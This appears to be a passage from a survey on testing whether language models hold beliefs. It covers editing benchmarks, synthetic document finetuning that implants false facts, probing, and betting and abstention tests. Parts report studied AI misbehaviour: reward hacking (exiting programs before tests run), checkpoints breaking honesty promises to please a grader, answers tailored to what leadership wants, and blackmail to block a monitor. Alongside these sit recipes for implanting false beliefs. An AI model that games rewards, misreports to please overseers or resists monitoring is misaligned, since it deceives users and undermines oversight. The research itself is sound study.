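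To judge whether a model failed to update a related fact, a tester has to know what the update should have been. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often unclear. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new. Under one influential approach, people should remove contradictions by giving up the beliefs that explain the least, but philosophers don't agree on a rule for choosing those beliefs.

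An edit can leave open which other facts should change. Suppose we edit a model so that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If a benchmark counts only an American Trudeau as correct, a model that makes Obama Canadian will fail without having reasoned badly. Denying a fact causes the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places.

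Even the Prince example is ambiguous. Dong and colleagues point out that when two people become siblings, either one may have joined the other's family. Cohen and colleagues say that Prince's mother should stay the same. But one of their rules for writing questions gives a person the same mother as their sibling, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too.

The correct conclusion from an edit can also depend on what the model has already learned. Dong and colleagues describe a question in which someone's location follows from where their university is. If the model has learned a different city for the university than the one in Wikidata, it can reason correctly from the edit and still be marked wrong. They tried removing such questions, replacing the intermediate fact (here, the university's location) with the model's own version, and putting that fact in the prompt.

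Several of the twelve problems that Hase and colleagues list concern the model more than the benchmark. A model trained on many people's writing may imitate different people in different contexts, so it may be unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Training a model to say that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* is also a lot like ordinary next-token prediction, and there is little reason to expect a few steps of it to make the model rationally revise related beliefs. Most benchmarks replace true facts with false ones, although earlier work found that correcting a model's mistakes is harder than adding falsehoods.

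To test edits against a definite right answer, researchers trained a small language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world based on Wikidata. In this world, someone who studied at a school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They fitted a statistical model to the same sentences and used Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how probable each related fact should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, so the edits did not carry over correctly to related facts.

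One good reply to the charge that the benchmarks are at fault is that many consequences of an edit are certain. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and Prince Roger Nelson has the same siblings as Prince. The objection is also weaker for the real changes in MQuAKE than for the invented ones. If James Watt created WALL-E, it is unclear whether he still worked for the University of Glasgow. A question about who is married to the new prime minister doesn't require imagining another world, yet the methods that edited weights did badly on real changes too.

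Testers can also describe the changed world more fully. Instead of saying only that Carminowe is Prince's sibling, the edit could say that Prince's parents adopted Carminowe, which makes clear whose parents change. Hase and colleagues note that edits usually lack a source and context, both of which help people decide what to conclude. Training the model on many documents written as if the claim were true is one way to provide them. But a longer description may state the consequences being tested, so the tester should keep a list of consequences that it never mentions.

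Another option is to accept any consistent set of answers. In the compatriots example, a tester could ask for both men's nationalities and count the edit as successful if they match. A model that calls Obama American and Trudeau Canadian would still fail, but a model would not have to guess which shared nationality the benchmark's designers had in mind.

### What success with the fact in the prompt shows

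Current methods have nearly closed the gap on MQuAKE by putting the new facts in the prompt and having the model write out its reasoning. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave models the new fact along with five worked examples of similar questions, which raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 20.6% with the fact alone to 87.3%. The examples came from MQuAKE, and the test items probably included leaked answers, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions. Wu and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 95.5%, even with irrelevant edits in some of the prompts. No method that edits weights has come close to these accuracies on questions of this kind.

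A model can get the final answer right without following the chain. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is also right. In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured both final-answer and hop-wise accuracy on a cleaned set of MQuAKE items. With Llama 3 8B, MeLLo scored 36.6% on final answers and 11.3% on hop-wise accuracy, while the paper's new method scored 65.3% and 46.3%. Hop-wise accuracy can be unfair because it rejects sensible routes that differ from the expected one.

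Some of the remaining failures happen because the software doesn't find the edit. Suppose the stored edit names a new US president, and the question is where the First Lady was born. If the model first generates the subquestion "Who is the First Lady?", the software may not match it with an edit about the president, in which case the model will answer from its weights. Liu and colleagues call this edit skipping.

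Checking each step can also show that a model used an edit even though its final answer was wrong. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model is told in its prompt that NASA makes the Volkswagen Caddy and is asked where the manufacturer has its headquarters. An earlier version of their model answered "Houston" instead of Washington, D.C. It had used the new fact about the Caddy but got the location of NASA's headquarters wrong, which the edit didn't mention.

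If a model succeeds when the fact is in the prompt, it can apply the fact, which helps rule out an application failure, but its weights may not contain the fact. MeLLo never changes the weights, so the model will name the old prime minister again once someone removes the stored edits. If a company always supplies those edits, it may be reasonable to say that the whole system uses the new fact, but that isn't evidence about the model by itself.

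After an edit to the weights, written reasoning can get the new fact only from the weights. ROME's multi-hop score rose from 7.4% to 19.9% with written reasoning, probably because the model could retrieve some new facts as separate written steps even though it couldn't use them internally. For such a model, an access table would list the new fact in the row for written reasoning, while the row for immediate answers might contain the old fact or nothing usable. A tester can fill in both rows by asking each question with and without written reasoning, leaving the edits out of the prompt both times.

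## Testing whether a model acts on facts implanted through documents

In pretraining, a model usually sees a well-known fact in many texts that mention it in different ways. A method like ROME instead changes a single association, and the model's other answers often don't change to match. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is closer to pretraining. Developers generate thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim, usually a false one, as true, then train the model further on them.

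### From a false claim to a finetuned model

Slocum and colleagues used the following procedure, shown here for the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F:

1. Describe the changed world. Several paragraphs present 450 °F as the standard temperature and add background, reasons and likely consequences. A description can settle questions that a one-sentence edit leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.
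2. Plan the documents. A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for each type.
3. Write and revise them. The language model writes each document, criticises it and produces a better version.
4. Limit how often the finetuned model will mention the claim. Each document begins with a short marker, which the model sees but doesn't learn to predict. The researchers also add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
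5. Finetune the model to predict each next token, as in pretraining.

For each claim, the researchers spent about $80 to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The false claim typically began to appear in a model's answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### Twenty-four claims and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues wanted to measure *belief depth*, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge when the model uses it, when it is challenged, and in the network's internal representations. They expected belief depth to depend on how plausible the claim was to begin with, so they divided 24 false facts into four groups.

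| Group | Conflict with what the model has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| Subtle | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Before the cutoff | Gives a false but conceivable account of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
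| After the cutoff | Concerns an event too recent for the training data to contradict | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |

The researchers implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods: prompting, direct editing of the weights, and SDF. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. To edit the weights, they split the description of the changed world into single-sentence statements and applied a method called AlphaEdit to each.

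Three kinds of test checked whether the model used the claim. For the claim about cakes, they included these:

- A downstream task, such as writing the control code for a smart oven or a web page with a sample recipe.
- A question about causal implications, such as which temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
- A Fermi estimate, which is a rough calculation from a series of assumptions. The model might estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperature they run at.

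Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true fact. The researchers left out ambiguous responses and calculated the score as a percentage of the rest, so a model that seldom revealed which temperature it was relying on could still score highly.

| Method | Use in tasks, implications and estimates | Response to challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Frequent, but weaker for egregious claims in downstream tasks | Often abandons the claim |
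| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor |
| SDF | Frequent, but weaker for egregious claims in downstream tasks | Usually keeps the claim, except for some egregious ones |

The results for events after the cutoff are the hardest to interpret. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that they had not happened. Even the original model often gave answers consistent with these false claims, because the false version seemed more likely. Across all the claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer was a fairly good predictor of how well SDF would work.

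One published example shows how a model might use an implanted claim in an estimate. The claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that fit Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked each model to estimate the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and quantitative finance in the northeastern United States. The SDF model cited the invented research as a reason for the subject's growth and estimated $66 million, while the prompted and edited models estimated about $23 million. One response from each model is weak evidence, because the assumed number of students could easily change if the model were sampled again. A tester should collect many estimates from the model before and after finetuning and compare their distributions.

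The variety of the documents also affected how widely the model used a claim. In one experiment, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety made little difference to performance on direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on the indirect tests. Some of that improvement may have come from documents that happened to state the consequences being tested.

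### What happens when someone challenges the claim

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in several ways. They told a model that it had just been finetuned on a false claim and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

Kansas voters rejected an amendment in 2022 that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but one implanted claim was that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers warned the SDF model about its finetuning, it still gave the false result, while the prompted model gave the correct one after the same warning. In tests on a different model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not consistently reduce agreement with the implanted claims, and the model seldom switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway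 through.

Results for the inverse cube law were more mixed. The model used the law in physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text, so the law's access table would need a separate row for each request. The finetuning had evidently not erased the inverse square law.

Asking a model to find errors also tells it that there is an error to find, which makes an egregious claim an obvious candidate. The test is still useful, because SDF models usually failed to identify the more plausible implanted claims as false. But the evidence from the physics problems still counts despite the model's success with the gravity text, because someone relying on the model for physics calculations would still get wrong answers.

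Simulated web search results had a stronger effect than argument. When a search returned a detailed account of the true fact, models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) often gave up the implanted claim. But the original model, before finetuning, often adopted the false claim when the search returned the false account. The SDF models' changes of answer may therefore reflect how readily they trust search results more than how firmly they hold the implanted claim.

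Slocum and colleagues also probed the models' internal activations. Standard truth probes usually classified the implanted claims as true after either SDF or prompting, except for the most egregious ones. Since prompted models often abandoned their claims when challenged, this result is weak evidence of lasting belief. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any single direction in the activations that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one for most claims, but not for any of the SDF claims about events after the cutoff or for three of the five about earlier events. The model might still believe a claim that can be separated this way, because the probe may be detecting a quirk of the documents, which used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

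### Separating belief from role-play

A model pretending to be a baker who recommends 450 °F would write the same recipe as a model that believes the claim. To compare the two, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that the false claims were true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, since a model that believes a claim has no reason to drop it when accuracy matters more. For the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did.

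In another control, the researchers finetuned a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true, then removed the instruction for the test. The model no longer gave the false claim. By contrast, labelling the documents as false reduced belief only in the egregious claims. The same training content can therefore lead to different results depending on whether the model learns it as part of a role.

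### Separating belief from salience

Salience is how readily a subject comes up in a model's answers or reasoning. A model trained on 40,000 documents about baking might mention oven temperatures in many places simply because so much of its training text discussed them. Slocum and colleagues found this effect with a claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the disease ALS. One finetuned model brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy.

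High salience can also be mistaken for self-knowledge. When the researchers told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked them to identify it, the models sometimes named the implanted subject. They named it about as often when asked for recently learned *true* information. They were probably naming a salient subject in both cases, so their answers were not evidence that they treated the claim as doubtful. The marker and the web pages in step 4 reduced these effects but did not eliminate them.

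The table shows how a tester could distinguish between the three explanations for the cake claim. The last control requires a second copy of the model, trained on an equal number of documents that give the usual 350 °F.

| Control | Belief | Role-play | Salience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that accuracy is critical because the cakes are for a medical study | Still uses 450 °F | Returns to 350 °F | Uses 350 °F |
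| Remove any instruction to adopt the claim | Still uses 450 °F | Returns to 350 °F | Uses 350 °F |
| Ask about an unrelated subject | Rarely mentions baking | Rarely mentions baking | Often mentions baking |
| Compare with the copy trained on 350 °F | The copies use different temperatures | The copies use different temperatures | Both mention baking and use the same temperature |

A model can believe a claim that is also unusually salient, so a real result may match more than one column. Comparing the model with a second copy is especially useful because both copies were exposed to text about baking equally often. If they set the oven differently, the difference must come from what the documents said about the oven setting.

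### Claims that models state but don't use

Too little salience causes the opposite problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models follow what they believe a grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. The researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite claims. In one version, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. The other version reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

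In early experiments, SDF reliably taught models to state these preferences when asked, but the models often did not use the information when writing code. The researchers therefore removed the marker and the ordinary web pages from the procedure. Training with the marker seems to make a model less likely to use the claim when the marker is absent, as it is in any normal task.

Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe further changes that sometimes helped. One was to write documents about the kind of task used in the test. For example, a model that has read that European regulators prefer defensive programming may not apply this when revising a TypeScript program, but documents about the regulators' rules for TypeScript make the connection easier. In several of their experiments, training three times on a smaller set of documents also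 worked better than training once on a larger set.

Putting the actual test prompts at the start of the training documents was the most effective change, but it badly damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation. This change also makes success less informative, because a model that has learned to connect the claim with one prompt may not use it anywhere else. The finetuning itself can also have side effects. Between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's responses trailed off into random text or something like a web page, and models lost some general ability. Before concluding that a model ignored an implanted claim, a tester should check that the model can still do the task.

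Even with the two changes, the claims rarely came up in some settings. Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different points in training) on ten additional programming tasks. Among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning, an implanted preference came up in about 1% of those from the early checkpoint and about 11% of those from the late one.

A model can use a claim without mentioning it, so these rates don't measure use directly. The pairs of opposite claims give better evidence. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

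The smaller difference at the early checkpoint doesn't necessarily mean that it believed the claim less. Actions depend on goals as well as beliefs, as with Ramsey's traveller, and the early checkpoint may have been less inclined to please the grader. Or the claim may have come up less often while it worked. In the experiments on programming style, all four checkpoints tested could state the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked, but the later ones tended to follow it more.

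A model's goals can also affect its answers to direct questions. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents stating that European law favored comprehensions and that the leadership favored loops. The model answered questions about European law correctly only 27% of the time. When they repeated the finetuning without the documents about the leadership, accuracy rose to 100%, so the low score was not caused by poor documents about European law.

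Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the claim about European law but tended to give the answer it predicted the leadership would want. In a separate run, 18% of responses did state both preferences correctly before choosing the leadership's. But another 33% mixed up which authority preferred which style, and this could be ordinary confusion between two similar sets of documents. A tester who implants competing claims should therefore also implant each one alone.

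### Supplying the claim in a tag

SDF requires a new finetuning run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and put the matching fact, in tags, before each document. They also included true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tags with falsehood, and ordinary questions with no tags, empty tags or an irrelevant fact in the tags.

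The next test used facts the model had never seen in training. One tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked for Apple's age, the model wrote that it remembered the founding date, then subtracted 1995 from 2023 and answered 28. It used the date from the tag without mentioning the tag.

Sutradhar and Roger define the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the fact and never cite the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate on new facts was 0.09 before training and 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. A single language model wrote both the training facts and the test facts, which may have made the test easier. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

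The belief rate was close to that of ordinary SDF on causal implications and Fermi estimates, except for events after the cutoff. It was lower on downstream tasks, where the model more often mentioned the prompt, and on questions that took the true fact for granted. The researchers also told each model twice that its answer was wrong. The original model kept the false claim in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%, but models with a separate SDF run for each claim kept it more often.

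The rule against mentioning the prompt is meant to separate belief from following an instruction, and it makes a large difference for bigger models. After training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on the supplied facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the 8-billion-weight model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but it also trained the model on the measure itself, so the model could earn the reward by learning not to say where the fact came from while still treating it as an instruction. In one unsuccessful run, the belief rate reached 1.0 because the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning.

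The researchers looked for independent evidence using the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that converts hidden states into likely words. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten most likely words meant something like "false" or "wrong". In the original model, the count averaged 0.53 just after the model read a false fact in the tag and 0.01 after a true one. After the document training, it averaged about 0.01 for both.

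This is better evidence than the belief rate, because the researchers hadn't trained the model on it. But when they put false statements in the prompt without the tag, the trained models still averaged more than 0.3, so the tag itself suppresses the signs of falsehood. The model may believe what is in the tag, or it may have learned not to check it. To tell these apart, a tester could put two contradictory facts in the tag and see whether the model notices.

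### A reframing that did not govern later training

Developers might also want an implanted claim to affect what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, it might make a program exit before the tests run. Earlier research found that models that learn to reward hack can also start behaving badly in unrelated situations. A prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this spread.

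Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could have the same effect in advance. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The finetuning seemed to work on the belief tests. The finetuned model endorsed this view much more than the original model did, whether it was asked directly, given related tasks or challenged. It also judged examples of its own reward hacking more favourably.

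The researchers then trained both models on 103 programming problems that rewarded hacking, and scored the models on ten measures of bad behaviour, such as blackmailing someone to prevent the introduction of a monitoring system. After learning to hack, the SDF model behaved worse than the original, though it should have behaved better if the reframing had worked. On a scale where higher is worse, average scores in its runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without SDF. Models that had the reframing in their prompts during training scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

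Low salience might explain part of this, because Jose and Stastny kept the marker and web pages that Højmark and colleagues had dropped. But the documents did have an effect on the programming tasks, where the SDF model learned to hack faster. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between reward hacking and other bad behaviour. In a comparison experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to hack adopted those views.

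It is debatable whether the failure counts against belief. The use criterion concerns a model's inferences and outputs, and a change to its weights during training is neither. A person who sincerely believes that a habit is harmless can still be changed by it. But the result shows that a model can pass a broad set of belief tests even when the implanted claim doesn't have the intended effect on later training. A developer counting on that effect has to test for it by running some of the training.

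## Comparing reported probabilities with decisions

A model can treat a claim as more or less likely instead of simply true or false. For example, it might report a 60% chance that a patient has kidney disease and then have to decide whether to recommend a test. A tester can check whether the decision makes sense for someone who thinks the chance is 60%, but can't check it against a single fact, because the patient may or may not have the disease.

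### The odds at which a bet is worth taking

A bet is the simplest decision that depends on a probability. Suppose a bet gains *r* points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't, and let *p* be the probability of the event. On average, accepting the bet is worth

*pr* − (1 − *p*) = *p*(*r* + 1) − 1

Declining is worth nothing. Someone who wants the highest average score should therefore accept when

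*p* > 1/(*r* + 1)

At 2 to 1 the threshold is 1/3, and at 19 to 1 it is 5%.

A model that reports a 60% probability of winning and refuses a bet at 2 to 1 gives up an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points per point staked. Perhaps it didn't use the 60% when it decided, or used it but worked out the wrong threshold. It might also be risk-averse, accepting a lower average payoff in return for a certain one.

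Risk aversion would have to be quite strong to explain this refusal. If losses weigh more than gains, a lost point would have to count more than three times as much as a point won. Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that people value the logarithm of their wealth. A person with those preferences would refuse the bet only if losing it cost them about three-quarters of their wealth.

A tester can check for risk aversion by offering the same odds on drawing a red ball from a bag of 60 red and 40 blue balls. A model that refuses this bet too probably either avoids bets in general or can't work out the threshold. If it accepts, the problem is more likely to be how it uses its own estimate. Risk aversion also can't explain a bet on the wrong side, since a cautious bettor can always decline to bet.

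### Bets against a model's own forecasts

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong-side bets in seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models. The first test used a fair coin and a market that priced heads at 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and only Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side, so most of the models could do the basic task.

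The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all opened after the models' training data ended. One asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers first obtained each model's probability, either by asking for a number or by measuring how likely it was to answer "T" rather than "F". In a separate conversation, they gave the model $100 to bet at the market price, which was 0.454 for "Yes" here. The price is the threshold from the formula above, so a model that thinks "Yes" is more than 45.4% likely should bet on "Yes".

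No model chose the side that matched its reported probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against most of their own forecasts. When the researchers told the models to maximise the logarithm of wealth instead of average winnings, each model still chose the same side about 90% of the time.

This may overstate the gap, because the models saw the market price only when they bet. Each question had at least 100 forecasters, so the price was good evidence about the answer. A model that first said 50% might sensibly drop to 40% after seeing a price of 45.4% and then bet on "No". The prompt warned that the market might be wrong, but it also told the model to form its own estimate before betting, and the researchers compared the bet with the estimate it had given earlier. A fairer test would show the model the price both when it states a probability and when it bets.

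Two further experiments avoided this problem because Pal and colleagues didn't require any particular threshold. In one, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues checked whether a model searched less as its confidence rose. In the other, a user told the models that their answer was wrong, and the test was whether a model kept its answer more often as its confidence rose. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on this second test and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

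The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 on the user challenge when they sampled 100 answers and counted how many agreed, but only 0.04 when they used the probabilities of "T" and "F". The model's behaviour was the same in both cases, so some of the apparent gap between belief and action must come from poor measurement of the belief.

### Answering despite a heavy penalty

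An exam that deducts marks for wrong answers also turns confidence into a decision. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. If *c* is the model's confidence in its answer, answering is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)λ on average, so the model should answer only when

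*c* ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is about 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100. The researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt but left each model to work out the threshold.

The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their reported confidence hardly changed either, so they weren't raising it to justify answering. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. The table shows results for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The last column shows how far, on average, the reported confidence was on the wrong side of the threshold, counting zero whenever the decision was right.

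| Model | Average reported confidence | Decisions that fit the threshold | Average distance on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | 19.2% | 36.8 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 25.6% | 15.9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 14.8% | 5.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 61.9% | 11.7 points |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest failure, because it kept answering when it reported around a 50% chance of being right. GPT-4.1-mini's decisions fit the rule even less often, but they mostly miss by a small margin. To do better, it would have to distinguish 90% confidence from 91% or 99%, which few people could do reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best score in the second-last column, probably because it was so overconfident that its reported confidence was often high enough to justify answering.

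The prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer. But the reported confidence contained information that the models could have used. When Wang and colleagues themselves applied the threshold to GPT-5-mini's reported confidence, its average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. These scores were divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a much closer link between confidence and abstention in a study with no penalties. Models answered a question and rated their confidence without knowing what would come next. They then saw their answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Four models without built-in reasoning abstained 6% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

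Kumaran took pairs of answers, one that the model later showed and one that it withheld, and calculated how often the shown answer had the higher confidence rating. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same calculation for pairs of right and wrong answers gave a lower figure in nearly every comparison, by a median of 0.13. The ratings were therefore better at predicting whether the model would show an answer than whether the answer was right.

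This is encouraging for someone testing consistency, but not for a user who takes 90% confidence to mean a 90% chance of being right. It is also compatible with models' failure to abstain under penalties, because confidence may help determine which answers a model withholds even though a stated penalty has little effect on how many it withholds.

### Beliefs and moves in games

Games let a tester calculate the best action for a given belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three games: a betting card game, a word game with a hidden impostor, and a repeated game in which two players each choose A or B. In the repeated game, the prompt gave the payoffs and the previous rounds, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability, which the model had to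 estimate from those rounds.

The researchers estimated this probability in two ways, by asking the model and by training a probe on its activations. The probe was usually more accurate, so the model had information about its opponent that it didn't report well. But the model didn't play according to either estimate. Choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

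The 95% counts games with any improvement, however small, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance.

Some of these errors had little to do with beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of such games one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In the example they print, B is better against both A and B, so a model that chooses A has failed to compare the four payoffs correctly. The models also had a strong preference for the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. They still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

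Changing the belief directly had a modest effect. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards a different estimate of the opponent, its play in the repeated game shifted in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the model's play far more, but didn't reliably improve it.

A model can also play well without holding the belief the tester is looking for. In one version, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, even though the researchers could barely tell from its activations which type it thought it faced. It may simply have responded to the opponent's past moves. A tester who saw only the good play might wrongly conclude that the model had identified the opponent's type.

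In a more recent model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measured how often models' actions in card games were the best response to their stated beliefs, in cases where the actions depended on the situation at all. Agreement exceeded chance by 0.19 for a Qwen model and 0.17 for a Mistral model, but was slightly below chance for an OLMo model.

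### When a reported probability could be the belief behind a decision

All these tests assume that the tester knows what the model is trying to achieve, which was the difficulty with Ramsey's traveller. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests reported probabilities without that assumption. It gives two conditions that must hold if a roughly rational decision-maker, with any preferences and some randomness in its choices, really believes the probability it reports.

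The first condition is that the report must contain everything the decision-maker knows about the outcome. For example, a model might report a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients but diagnose it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model must have had information that the 30% left out. Formally, the action *a* and the true outcome θ must be independent given the reported probability *p*. A risk-averse decision-maker would also satisfy this condition, so risk aversion can't explain a violation.

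The second condition is that decisions must move in a consistent direction as the probability rises. With two actions, the model should never become less likely to choose a particular one of them. With three or more, let *d* be how much better each action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and let *q*(*p*) be the chance that the model chooses that action at probability *p*. The sum of *q*(*p*) × *d* over all the actions must never fall as *p* rises. The tester doesn't know the values of *d*, so the model fails only if no possible values meet this condition.

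Neither condition is enough alone. A model that chose its reports and its actions at random would pass the first, because its actions would reveal nothing about the patient. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes both, some roughly rational decision-maker with the beliefs it reports could have produced the same data. They note that the model may still not hold those beliefs, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

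The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four kinds of medical case: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in babies. For each of 200 cases per condition, each model reported a probability in one conversation and decided in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

To test the first condition, the researchers trained a separate program to predict the true outcome from the reported probability, then added the model's decision to see how much the prediction improved. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama and 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. A more sensitive statistical test found that the decision contained some information missing from the reported probability in all 16 combinations of model and condition. Results on the second condition were better. Nine combinations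 clearly passed, six were borderline, and only Llama on fever clearly failed.

A model could fail the first condition even if the same belief produced both its reported probability and its decision. If its reports are a little noisy, it might report 30% sometimes when its belief is 25% and sometimes when it is 35%. The decision then gives more evidence of the belief, so it helps predict the outcome. To distinguish noise from information that the model consistently leaves out of its reports, a tester needs more than one report and one decision per case.

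### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers about each case and tested whether a single number could predict them. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: does a patient in a US health survey have chronic kidney disease?
- Werewolf, a game of hidden roles: is a particular player one of the werewolves?
- Social science: which of two versions of an experiment produced the higher average result?

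Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a choice of range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for an ordinary decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 used the thresholds 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, each presented in three ways. For the 33.3% threshold, the model had to:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%;
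- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case was twice as costly as screening a healthy person; or
- accept or decline a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not.

Someone who wants the best average result should make the same choice all three times. The models could write out their reasoning before every answer.

The researchers treated a model's belief about each case as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which each answer reflected imperfectly. The probability reports varied around *z*. For each kind of decision, the chance of choosing "yes" followed the formula

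log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

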